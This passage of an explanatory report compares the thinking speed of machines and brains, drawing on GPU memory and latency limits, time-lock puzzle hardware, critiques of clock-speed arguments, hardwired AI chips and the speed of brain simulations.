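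A designer with a fixed power budget therefore has to choose between a large memory used slowly and a small one used quickly. In Cannell's view the brain is at one extreme, because its synapses all store information and compute with it in parallel. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips and has to fetch it. Cannell calculates that moving the data for one step of a brain-sized network about 3 cm would use 3 kilojoules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second.

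Cannell concludes that GPUs are much better at running many minds than at running one mind quickly. By his estimate, a single GPU from 2021 could do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's own speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand GPUs could hold the network. Once a GPU has fetched a connection strength from memory, it can use it for many copies of the network in little extra time. The thousand GPUs could therefore run about a thousand copies at roughly human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster.

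Several readers disagreed with Cannell's inferences about AI. One objected that the brain's efficiency matters only to something with the brain's tiny energy budget. This reader argued that electricity was probably less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so developers would gladly use thousands of times more energy for a faster or more capable machine. Cannell replied that using more power to run extra GPUs would provide more copies of an AI, not a faster one. He expected that hardware with memory and arithmetic in the same place could eventually run large networks at high speed, but probably only after AI had reached human level on GPUs.

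The objectors seem right that adding chips can moderately speed up a single copy of a network, but Cannell seems right that a thousandfold speedup is out of reach for this kind of hardware. A recent GPU with 192 gigabytes of memory, read at 8 terabytes per second, needs 24 ms to read all of it once, so a network that fills the memory can complete about 40 runs per second. If engineers spread the same network over ten times as many GPUs, each one holds a tenth of it and needs only 2.4 ms. The gain ends when messages between chips take longer than reading the memory. If a run requires 100 exchanges in a row at 2.37 microseconds each, these take 0.24 ms in total, so the network could become at most about 100 times faster.

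Another reader questioned whether a machine would need a brain-sized network. Brains have to solve problems in few steps, which may force them to use far more memory than a method with more steps would need. A program with only two clock cycles to find the sine of an angle has to look it up in a huge table, but with 200 cycles it can calculate the sine using almost no memory. An AI might save memory in the same way by combining a large parallel processor with a small, very fast serial one. Nobody knows how much of human thinking could be compressed this way.

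### A chain of 80 trillion squarings

In April 1999, to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, Rivest set a time-lock puzzle of the kind he had proposed three years earlier. The puzzle, LCS35, required about 80 trillion squarings in a row with a 2,048-bit modulus, which Rivest meant to take 35 years. Whoever solved it would open a time capsule.

In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he chose the number. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings per second in Java. At that speed the puzzle would have taken about 845 years, but he assumed the solver would keep moving to faster computers. He expected chips to become 22% faster each year until 2012, or 13 times faster in total, and 7.5% faster each year after that. In his original announcement, quoted in The Register (2019),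 he expected clock rates of about 10 GHz by 2012.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, came across the puzzle in 2015. He replaced the Java program with GMP, a free library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and ran it on one core of his home computer, which had an ordinary Intel Core i7-6700 processor (MIT CSAIL, *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*). He told Wired that it ran day and night except during holidays and power cuts (*A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*). Fabrot reached the answer on 15 April 2019, after about three years and three months.

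That is about 780,000 squarings per second, or 260 times Rivest's starting figure. Rivest's forecast implies about 58,000 per second for the middle of Fabrot's run. He underestimated the speed of squaring by a factor of about 13, even though he overestimated future clock speeds.

A faster clock explains only a factor of eight in the 260-fold gain. Fast desktop chips ran at about 500 MHz in early 1999, and Fabrot's could reach 4 GHz. Modern processors also multiply 64-bit numbers directly, while those of 1999 handled 32 bits, so each squaring now takes a quarter as many small multiplications. The remaining factor of about eight probably comes from better software and from processors that complete several instructions per tick.

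A second group, called Cryptophage and led by former Intel engineer Simon Peffers, solved the puzzle on 10 May 2019 after two months of computing. It used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular job, and a squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University. The FPGA must have done about 15 million squarings per second, about 20 times as many as Fabrot's processor and 5,000 times as many as Rivest estimated for 1999.

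Clock rate is a poor guide to serial speed, even for a job made up entirely of dependent steps. FPGAs have slow clocks, but *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzle* (2023) lists a later FPGA design by Eric Pearson that did 38 million squarings per second at 0.16 GHz, with a smaller, 1,024-bit modulus. An Apple M1 Pro processor at 3.23 GHz did 2.3 million. The Apple chip needed about 1,400 clock ticks per squaring, and the FPGA needed about four.

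The FPGA is faster because a squaring consists of many smaller operations, most of which do not depend on each other. An ordinary core does a few of them at a time, while an FPGA can do nearly all of them at once. The main obstacle is carrying. In ordinary column addition, a carried digit can change the next column, and so on along the whole number. Jane Street's *really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* describes a circuit that avoids this by splitting a 1,024-bit number into 64 pieces and giving each piece a spare bit, so that a carry only has to reach the neighbouring piece.

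All the solvers still had to do 80 trillion squarings one after another. They gained speed by making each squaring faster, and hardware designers have kept reducing the time per squaring. In a contest later in 2019, the best entry cut the time for a 1,024-bit squaring from 50 to 28.6 nanoseconds, according to Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019). The speaker in *Hardware Accelerated RSA*, a talk from 2020, expected a custom chip to need less than 10 nanoseconds. At 5 nanoseconds each, 80 trillion squarings would take less than five days.

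These gains will run out, because a squaring cannot take less time than the longest chain of gates inside it. Some of the progress since 1999 also came from one-time changes, such as replacing a slow program. There may be a little more to gain by not treating each squaring as a separate step. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2019) noted on his microblog that he and Jonathan Sorenson had described such a method in 2007 for some kinds of hardware. He guessed that the speedup would grow only with the logarithm of the amount of hardware, so that each doubling of the hardware would add the same small amount.

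## Does a faster clock mean faster thought?

A faster clock can speed up thought, but not by the same factor. When a computer runs a large language model, its clock ticks tens or hundreds of thousands of times for each layer of the network. The ratio of clock rates to neurons' firing rates is therefore a poor measure of how much faster a machine thinks. People who dispute the ratio are often considering different things, some the laws of physics and others existing machines or their cost.

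### The argument from component speed

Bostrom gave the best-known version of this comparison in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He put the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 spikes per second (200 Hz) and the clock rate of a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz, which is ten million times higher, or seven orders of magnitude.

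Bostrom concluded in this passage that brains are bad at computations with many sequential steps, in line with the hundred-step rule. Many important algorithms are hard to run in parallel. He therefore expected that a mind with both the brain's talent for pattern-matching and a fast sequential processor could do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently. He did not conclude here that a machine would think ten million times faster. What he called speed superintelligence, a mind like a person's but much faster, is a separate idea.

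Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares went further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they turned the ratio into a speed of thought. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed 1,000 transistor operations for each spike and still found that a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. With a billion operations per second, the sum is:

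1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

A neuron that fires 100 times a second takes 10 milliseconds per spike, while a computer can do a thousand operations in a row in one microsecond. If those thousand operations could replace one spike, the computer would run 10,000 times faster and finish a day's thinking in about nine seconds.

"Transistor operations" could mean clock cycles or the switching of single logic gates. A billion per second is typical for clock cycles, but a signal passes through many gates in each cycle. If an operation is one gate, which takes about 10 picoseconds, a thousand in a row take 10 nanoseconds and the factor rises to a million. Yudkowsky and Soares used the slower clock rate, so their allowance covers at least 15,000 gates in a row.

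*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, explains the allowance. In the simplest model of a brain, every neuron is either firing or not. Engineers could store that pattern in transistors and compute the next one with fixed circuits, so the device would run at transistor speed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this model is probably too crude to do a brain's work, because real spikes vary in shape and strength, and a device with fixed rules could not learn. They therefore suppose that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state and have to change 1,000 times in sequence whenever the neuron spikes.

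They also wrote that they meant the comparison as a lower bound on what physics permits, not as a forecast of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. The thousand steps cover the information in the spike, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that scientists disagree on how many transistors that computation needs, but said they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand switches in a row.

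### From clock ticks to tokens

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil argued that such comparisons are misleading. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, calculated how long a GPU takes to do something useful.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, it runs data through all of its layers in order, which engineers call a forward pass. Most of the work in each layer is matrix multiplication, in which the computer multiplies its current numbers by a large table of connection strengths, or weights, and adds up the results. A layer can't start until the previous one has finished, and the model can't start on the next token until it has produced the current one.

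Erdil's calculation goes as follows, with figures for hardware that was in use in 2024:

1. The clock of an NVIDIA A100 GPU ticks up to 1.41 billion times per second, but nothing useful finishes in one tick. Reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350.
2. With these delays and the time needed to start each program on the chip, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 ticks.
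3. A multiplication that uses most of the chip's arithmetic capacity has to be much larger, and takes at least 100 microseconds.
4. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications in a row, which makes 200 per token.
5. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model can write 50 tokens per second.

This limit applies to a single piece of text. The GPUs can work on many users' texts during the same 20 milliseconds, so their throughput is much higher. Erdil also chose a favourable design, in which the two halves of each layer run at the same time. In the standard design they run one after the other, which doubles the number of sequential multiplications and cuts the speed to 25 tokens per second.

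Erdil's description of 50 tokens per second as not far from human reading speed seems too modest. A comment under the post converts it to roughly 20 words per second, which is about five times as fast as most people read and 20 times as fast as a quick typist writes. Both ratios are still far below ten million.

Erdil preferred to compare throughput. He assumed the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on 20 watts, about as many as an H100, the best AI chip of the time, does on 700 watts. One forward pass of a leading model took about 10^11 to 10^12 operations, so a computer with the brain's throughput could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second if nothing else slowed it down. He concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

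This is a good reason to think a brain does more work in a second than a model does in writing 50 tokens. It doesn't show which of them finishes a chain of dependent steps sooner.

Erdil's better argument was that a comparison of thinking speed has to account for quality. Small models write faster than large ones but make more mistakes, so counting tokens alone would make the worst model look like the fastest thinker. A calculator is faster than either, but only at arithmetic. Another commenter suggested comparing people and models only on tasks that both can do, and estimated that models were then 10 to 100 times faster. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out tasks that only one of them can do.

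One commenter pointed out that Erdil's criticism applies to neurons too, since a single spike is no more a useful piece of thinking than a clock tick is. Erdil agreed, and took this as another reason not to compare the two rates.

### How much of the delay is a choice

The 100 microseconds in Erdil's calculation is the time for a multiplication that keeps the GPU busy. An operator willing to waste most of each chip's capacity could use much smaller multiplications and spread the model over more chips. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second. This estimate leaves out the time the chips need to exchange results, but it shows that much of the 20 milliseconds comes from using the hardware efficiently.

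*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), which Erdil co-wrote, attributes even the 4.5-microsecond minimum to overheads in off-the-shelf software for the A100 rather than to a physical limit.

Newer GPUs have the same problem. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) examined a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs running GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights. The model uses only some of its weights for each token, and these take up about 21 gigabytes in a compact number format. The server can read 64 terabytes per second, enough for 3,047 tokens per second, but real systems are much slower. Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, and the GPU spends much of its time starting and stopping them.

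A newer system, TileRT, combines the whole model into one program that stays on the GPU. In Shan and colleagues' benchmark, it produced 494 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 136 for the best conventional system at the same numerical precision. Most of that gain came from software, since TileRT's GPUs were no faster than the conventional system's.

Chip designers can also remove some of the fixed delays. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes a chip that OpenAI designed to reduce them. The chip ran the large model DeepSeek R1 at more than 700 tokens per second for one user.

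### Counting operations or counting steps in a row

The 10,000-times claim set off another argument on the forum LessWrong and on social media in 2025. Critics objected that a thousand transistor operations could not do the work of a spike. A neuron has thousands of synapses, each synapse needs at least one arithmetic operation, and each arithmetic operation takes thousands of transistors. One critic would not rule out billions of transistor operations per spike.

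The AI researcher and novelist Max Harms answered that this counts total operations instead of serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. The number of operations determines how much circuitry a machine needs, but with enough circuitry, only the serial depth determines how long the computation takes. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each with its own weight. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the products takes 1,999 operations. But the multiplications can all happen at once, and adding the products in pairs takes ten rounds, so the depth is 11.

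Harms's distinction is correct and answers the objection as the critics put it. But it doesn't show that a thousand steps are enough, because that depends on how complicated a neuron is. Beniaguev, Segev and London needed artificial networks with five to eight layers to predict the spikes of a detailed model neuron. If multiplying takes about eight clock cycles and each round of addition takes four, a layer with 1,000 inputs takes about 50 cycles. Eight layers then take about 400 cycles, well within the thousand-step limit.

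However, those networks made a new prediction for every millisecond, so a neural step of 10 milliseconds would require ten predictions. If these have to run one after another, they take 4,000 cycles, and the speedup at 1 GHz falls from 10,000 to 2,500. The number of cycles might be lower for a simpler model of the neuron or higher for a faithful one.

One participant tried to refute the claim by estimating that an H100 GPU needs about a million cycles to calculate one round of spikes in a group of 7,000 neurons that are all connected to each other. The connections form a 7,000 by 7,000 table of weights, and the estimate is for multiplying two such tables together. One round of spikes only requires multiplying the table by a list of 7,000 numbers, which takes 7,000 times less arithmetic.

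The slow part is then fetching the weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the H100 can read all 49 million from its main memory in about 15 microseconds, or 26,000 cycles. It would still be almost 700 times faster than the neurons, but it would take about 26 times the allowance of 1,000 cycles. This delay comes from moving data and has little to do with the depth of the calculation.

Harms mainly criticized the book's argument for ignoring the time needed to move information, which he thought might be the greater bottleneck. He also doubted that faster components would always lead to quicker decisions, since a machine might use its extra speed to think for longer.

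### The argument from heat

Another reply to Erdil compared how much power brains and chips use per unit of volume. A fast processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if it is a millimetre thick. A brain gives off about 10 watts from roughly 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. By this estimate, chips use 100,000 times as much power in the same space.

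The commenter who made this argument thought that brains run far more slowly than they could because biology and evolution restricted their design. Chips already run close to the limits that heat imposes. Once someone works out how to do the brain's computation in silicon, the greater power should therefore allow a much higher speed. In the 2025 debate, the same commenter said that power density differs by a factor of about 10,000 and argued that the match with the book's figure was no coincidence.

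The argument leaves out how much computing each watt provides. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain for the same number of operations. At 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, a brain-sized block of these chips would use a megawatt and do about 1,400 times as many operations per second as a brain. The calculation also leaves no room for cooling between the chips, so the block would overheat. Heat therefore allows a large speedup, but the estimate is too rough to show that it would be 10,000-fold rather than 1,000-fold.

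### A machine with every connection wired in

In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips described what it would take to run a network near the clock rate. A brain has separate hardware for every connection, while an H100 has the equivalent of about 564,000 multipliers and reuses them for one group of weights after another. The engineer imagined a machine with a multiplier for every weight. For a model with 175 billion weights, it would need 310,384 times as much silicon as one H100, and the engineer estimated that it could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

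Another commenter replied that such a machine would be too large to run that fast. With 10^15 multipliers, about one for each synapse in a brain, it would need nearly two billion times as much silicon as an H100, or about two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so signals could cross the machine only about 300,000 times per second.

The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of separate chips, each with its own fast clock, and place chips that work on the same layer close together. The other commenter pointed out that messages between distant chips would still take just as long. Both points are right. Grouping the chips shortens most signal paths, but the delay for a token still includes every trip that signals must make in sequence. But even 300,000 steps per second would be 3,000 times the brain's rate of about 100.

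The engineer did not expect anyone to build the machine, because slower systems that share their hardware among many users get much more value from the same silicon and electricity.

Since then, Taalas, a company in Toronto, has built a small machine with some of these features. Each of its chips holds the weights of a single model permanently in its circuits. Bajic announced in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company's first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion weights, at 17,000 tokens per second for each user. According to Taalas, the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, about the same area as an H100.

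The chip therefore holds about 14,000 times as many weights as the engineer expected to fit in that area. It has fewer than seven transistors per weight, far too few to give each weight its own full multiplier, so it must compute in a way that needs fewer transistors. It also stores most weights in only three or six bits each, which Bajic says makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

At this density, 10^15 weights would fit on about 125,000 chips with a total area of roughly 100 square metres. Light crosses a square of that size in about 33 nanoseconds, so distance would be a much smaller problem than it seemed in the forum exchange. The delays at each end of the links between chips probably matter more. But nobody has shown that a network of this size would work with such compact weights, or that one weight can replace one synapse.

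A chip with fixed weights can hardly learn, which is the weakness Yudkowsky and Soares noticed in their simplest brain. Bajic says that users can fine-tune the Llama chip by adding small sets of adjustable weights, but a new model needs a new chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers of material change between designs, and that Taalas needs about two months to prepare one. The company is designing its second chip for models with about 20 billion weights. Zuhair's *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon* reports that Taalas gives a speed of 12,000 tokens per second on 30 chips for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights.

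### What physics allows

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that physics allows machines to think much faster than people. Transistors are fast enough, and signals travel far faster through wires and glass fibre than through nerves. Even calculations that allow for complicated neurons or a kilometre-wide machine give speedups in the thousands. The exact figure of 10,000 is less certain, because nobody knows how many steps in a row a machine needs to do a neuron's work. The factor of ten million compares the speeds of components, and neither side has given a reason to expect thought to speed up by that much.

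Signal delays, which make large machines slower, also limit how much extra processors can help. *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (2025) cites a lower bound by Fisher on the time t that a parallel machine needs for a job. If the job has T operations and the machine fills d dimensions of space, then t grows at least in proportion to:

T^(1/(d+1))

In time t, a signal in a three-dimensional machine can reach a number of processors proportional to t³. Each processor can do a number of operations proportional to t, so the total number that can contribute to the answer grows at most as about t⁴. Once a machine is large enough for distance to matter, a job with 10,000 times as many operations therefore takes at least ten times as long, however many processors the machine has.

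Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* reaches a similar conclusion for a computer that uses all the energy available to it. A large computer of this kind has to work mostly in parallel, and a smaller one is better suited to jobs with long chains of steps. Only a computer compressed into a black hole would be entirely serial. According to Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), many theoretical limits are so far from current practice that they barely constrain engineers, so for now the design of the machine matters more than the speed of light.

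### What engineers could build with today's chips

Erdil was right that no existing machine runs a large model anywhere near its clock rate. Yudkowsky and Soares write that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster using only hardware that existed in 2025. That is plausible if "hardware" means transistors, but they have not shown it for the computers people had built from them by then.

Newer systems run at least ten times faster than Erdil's 50 tokens per second, so that figure was not a firm limit. Layers are a better unit than tokens for comparing these systems with a brain, because in each layer, as in each neural step, units add up weighted inputs and pass on a result.

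| System | Tokens per second | Layers per second | Multiple of the brain's 100 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's 100-layer model, efficient multiplications | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |
| The same model, shortest possible multiplications | 1,100 | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek R1 (61 layers) on OpenAI's chip | 700 | 43,000 | 430 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) on Taalas's chip | 17,000 | 540,000 | 5,400 |

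The first two rows are calculations and the others are measurements. If one neuron does the work of five to eight layers, the multiples are five to eight times smaller. The multiples also don't show how much sooner a machine would finish a thought, because a model may need far more layers in a row than a brain needs neural steps. The fastest system in the table also runs a model with less than a ten-thousandth as many weights as a brain has synapses.

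Buying more GPUs speeds up a model only up to a point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculated that the time per token has a minimum however much one spends, because exchanges among more GPUs take longer. Other hardware could go further. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern lists ten ways to reduce delays, including smaller models, heavier cooling and weights built permanently into the hardware. Gwern guesses that together they could cut the time for one programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. The guess depends on the improvements multiplying together without making the model much worse, which nobody has tested.

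### What people can afford

Erdil's case is strongest on cost. A GPU produces each token much more cheaply when many users share it, because it fetches the weights once for all of them. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200. The tenfold gain in speed therefore made each token cost about 30 times as much.

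A fast copy of the model also writes ten times as many tokens per second, so running it costs about 300 times as much as running a slow one. For work that can be split up, the same money would buy 300 slow copies, which together would write about 30 times as much text. Someone whose task is a long chain of dependent steps might still prefer the fast copy, and some customers already pay extra for speed. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai use TileRT for high-speed versions of their models, even though the software can serve only one request at a time per server.

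## How fast do computer models of brains run?

The fastest digital model of a realistic piece of brain runs about 23 times faster than real time. It covers one square millimetre of cortex and uses very simple neurons. Larger or more detailed models run 15 to several thousand times slower than real time. Analogue chips can run small networks up to 10,000 times faster than real time, but they are hard to scale up.

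These speeds matter for whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Some writers have argued that an emulation could run two million times faster than a person, because signals travel at about 200 million metres per second in a computer and about 100 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres. No one has emulated a human brain yet, so the best evidence of speed comes from the simulations that neuroscientists use to study brain activity.

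### How a simulation works

Most large simulations use "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, each of which is little more than a voltage. Incoming spikes raise or lower the voltage, and otherwise it drifts back to a resting value. The program resets it each time the neuron fires.

The program divides the neurons among many processors and moves them all forward by a short time step, often 0.1 ms. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, describe the cycle that such programs repeat:

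1. Update: each processor calculates the new voltages of its own neurons and notes which ones fire.
2. Collect: it packs the list of firing neurons into a message.
3. Exchange: the processors send each other these messages.
4. Deliver: each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron on the lists it receives. It adds the strength of each synapse to the target neuron's input for the time step in which the spike is due to arrive.

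### The ceiling on speed

Processors can sometimes run several time steps before exchanging spikes. If the shortest signal delay between neurons in the model is 1 ms, a spike on one processor cannot affect neurons on another until at least 1 ms of model time later. Each processor can therefore calculate ten steps of 0.1 ms on its own. It then has to wait for the others, because a spike from one of them might change what its neurons do next.

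Each exchange therefore lets the model advance by at most the shortest delay, which limits how much faster than life it can run:

speedup factor ≤ shortest delay / time for one exchange

If an exchange takes 1 microsecond, a simulation can run at most 100 times as fast as real time when the shortest delay is 0.1 ms, and at most 1,000 times as fast when it is 1 ms. Real simulations are slower because the calculations also take time. With 4 microseconds of calculation in each cycle, the maximum for a 0.1 ms delay falls from 100 to 20.

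A network delay of one microsecond is realistic for current hardware. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across the network of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) gives the delay of InfiniBand, a common type of supercomputer network, as 5 microseconds for an older version and 0.5 for a modern one. If the shortest delay between neurons in the model is 0.1 ms, the simulation can run at most 20 times faster than real time on the older version and 200 times faster on the modern one.

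Even a single GPU has a similar limit. Starting a program on one takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and a popular simulator called GeNN starts four programs in each time step. Those starts take at least 10 microseconds per step, so GeNN can't run a model with 0.1 ms steps more than about ten times faster than real time.

The same formula gives the two-million figure if an exchange takes no longer than the signal's journey. A spike travelling at 100 metres per second crosses 10 cm in 1 millisecond, while a signal in a computer crosses the same distance in 0.5 nanoseconds, two million times faster. But an actual exchange takes about 2,000 times longer than the signal's journey, which lowers the ceiling to 1,000.

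Designers can loosen the limit somewhat. Signals take longer to travel between neurons that are far apart in the brain, so a simulation can keep neighbouring neurons on the same chip and let chips that hold distant neurons exchange spikes less often. In Feng and colleagues' model of a human brain, a message had about 76 time steps on average to reach its destination, although some had only one. Their program sends the urgent messages first and the others while the processors are calculating.

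The shortest delay is also partly a modelling choice. A signal takes at least about 0.5 ms to cross a typical chemical synapse, so a model with delays of 0.1 ms has a lower speed ceiling than most real connections require. Some neurons also signal through direct electrical contacts with almost no delay, but these connect close neighbours, which can share a processor.

### One square millimetre of cortex

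The standard speed test is a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The neurons are the simple leaky type and fire about three times per second on average. At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. Senk and colleagues collected later results, and Schöfmann and colleagues have since added the current record.

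| Year | Hardware | Speed relative to life |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a brain-inspired computer | 20 times slower |
| 2018 | 12 servers with ordinary processors | 2.5 times slower |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with improved software | Same speed |
| 2022 | 2 servers with newer processors | 1.9 times faster |
| 2022 | IBM system with 345 reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) | 4 times faster |
| 2023 | 1 gaming GPU | 3.7 times faster |
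| 2023 | neuroAIx, a system of 35 FPGAs | 20 times faster |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore AI chips | 22.7 times faster |

SpiNNaker did badly at first because its designers had planned for time steps of 1 ms, while this model needs steps of 0.1 ms to be accurate. A year later, engineers ran the model in real time on the same type of chip, mainly by dividing the work differently.

The Graphcore chips are fast because they store everything in small memories next to their cores. Schöfmann and colleagues spread the model over 5,888 cores, or about 13 neurons per core. At 22.7 times biological speed, a cycle takes 4.4 microseconds. Each core runs six threads, or separate streams of instructions, and each thread processes an average of only 2.7 synapses per cycle. But the researchers estimate that the busiest thread processes about 18, and all the others have to wait for it.

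Using eight chips instead of four slowed the simulation to 15.6 times biological speed. Each core had less to do, but spikes had to travel between more chips, and the extra communication added more time than the extra cores saved.

Neuroscientists would like to run this model 100 times faster than real time, because learning unfolds over hours or days. Senk and colleagues think this is plausible with specialised hardware. At that speed, each time step, including the exchange, would have to finish within 1 microsecond.

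### Larger and more detailed models

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed relative to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square millimetre of cortex (2026) | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 times faster |
| Visual areas of a macaque monkey (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 times slower |
| Mouse cortex with detailed neurons (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | 32 times slower |
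| Artificial test network (2026) | 860 million | 860 billion | 240 processor cores | 6,700 times slower |
| Network the size of a human brain (2022) | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 times slower |

The macaque result comes from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. Their model covers 32 areas of cortex, but only one square millimetre of each.

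Speed depends more on how much hardware each neuron gets than on the size of the model. The test network in *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) has 1% as many neurons as a human brain, yet it ran about 100 times slower than the human-sized network in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). Each core running the smaller network had to handle 3.6 million neurons.

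The largest run so far, by Feng and colleagues, simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's computers. When the researchers made both the network and the machine 128 times larger, the calculation time barely changed. Using four times as many computers for the same whole-brain network made the simulation about 3.8 times faster.

But these gains shrink as each computer has less to do. For a network half the size of the brain, the last doubling of the machine, to 18,432 computers, increased the speed by only about 50%, because the computers no longer had enough calculation to do while they waited for messages.

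Simulating neurons in detail is harder than simulating many of them. The mouse-cortex simulation, by the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions, divides each neuron into hundreds of connected compartments. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of 86 connected brain regions. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate, and that such detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time.

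Fugaku has 7.6 million cores, so this simulation had almost one core for every neuron and still ran slower than real time. To speed it up much by adding cores, programmers would have to split individual neurons across cores. The parts of a neuron affect each other without the delay of a synapse, so those cores would have to exchange data during every time step.

Even this model leaves out learning and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave), and its sensory input is crude. Neulite's *Publication*, a page from the developers of the simulation software, lists the neurons as "perisomatic", meaning that only the area around the cell body responds actively, while the dendrites (the neuron's branches) just conduct signals. The model therefore probably misses much of the computation that real dendrites do.

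Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany are preparing a human-scale simulation on JUPITER, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports a caution from Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex that matching the brain's size does not make a model a simulation of the brain. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need. The simple simulated neurons reproduce some statistics of real brain activity, such as irregular firing, but that is far from reproducing what a person thinks or does.

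### Analogue chips

The BrainScaleS chips, developed at Heidelberg University, avoid time steps altogether. Each neuron has its own electrical circuit, in which a capacitor stores charge and slowly leaks it, as a neuron's membrane does. In the simplest case, the circuit and the membrane obey the same equation:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + I

Here V is the voltage, dV/dt is how fast it changes, E is the resting voltage and I is the incoming current. C is the capacitance and g measures how easily charge leaks out. The charge leaks away in a time of about C/g, which is roughly 10 ms in a neuron. If engineers choose a capacitor and a leak for which C/g is 1 microsecond, the circuit behaves like a neuron running 10,000 times faster. All the circuits on the chip run this way at the same time.

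Senk and colleagues report that a reduced version of the Potjans-Diesmann model ran at 10,000 times biological speed on BrainScaleS-1. This system uses a whole wafer, a disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into separate chips. The newer BrainScaleS-2 runs at about 1,000 times biological speed.

The full model doesn't fit on the wafer, which has 196,000 neuron circuits but only 43 million synapses, about a seventh of the number required. A neuron with thousands of inputs also needs several joined circuits, which leaves fewer neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full model would take more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips. An ordinary processor can handle millions of neurons in turn at a lower speed, but an analogue chip needs physical circuits for every neuron and synapse. At the density of BrainScaleS-1, 100 trillion synapses would fill 2.3 million wafers, although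 a newer manufacturing process could fit more on each.

Communication also becomes harder. A neuron that fires three times per second in the brain fires 30,000 times per second on the wafer, and the connections have to carry all those spikes. A microsecond of delay between two wafers would be equivalent to 10 ms in the brain. That might be acceptable between distant brain regions, but it is far too long between neighbouring neurons, whose spikes should arrive within about 0.1 to 0.3 microseconds at this speed.

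The circuits also restrict what researchers can simulate. To run the reduced model, they had to replace its synapses with a type that the hardware supports. Simulating a different type of synapse on a digital computer only requires new software.

### How fast would people choose to run emulations?

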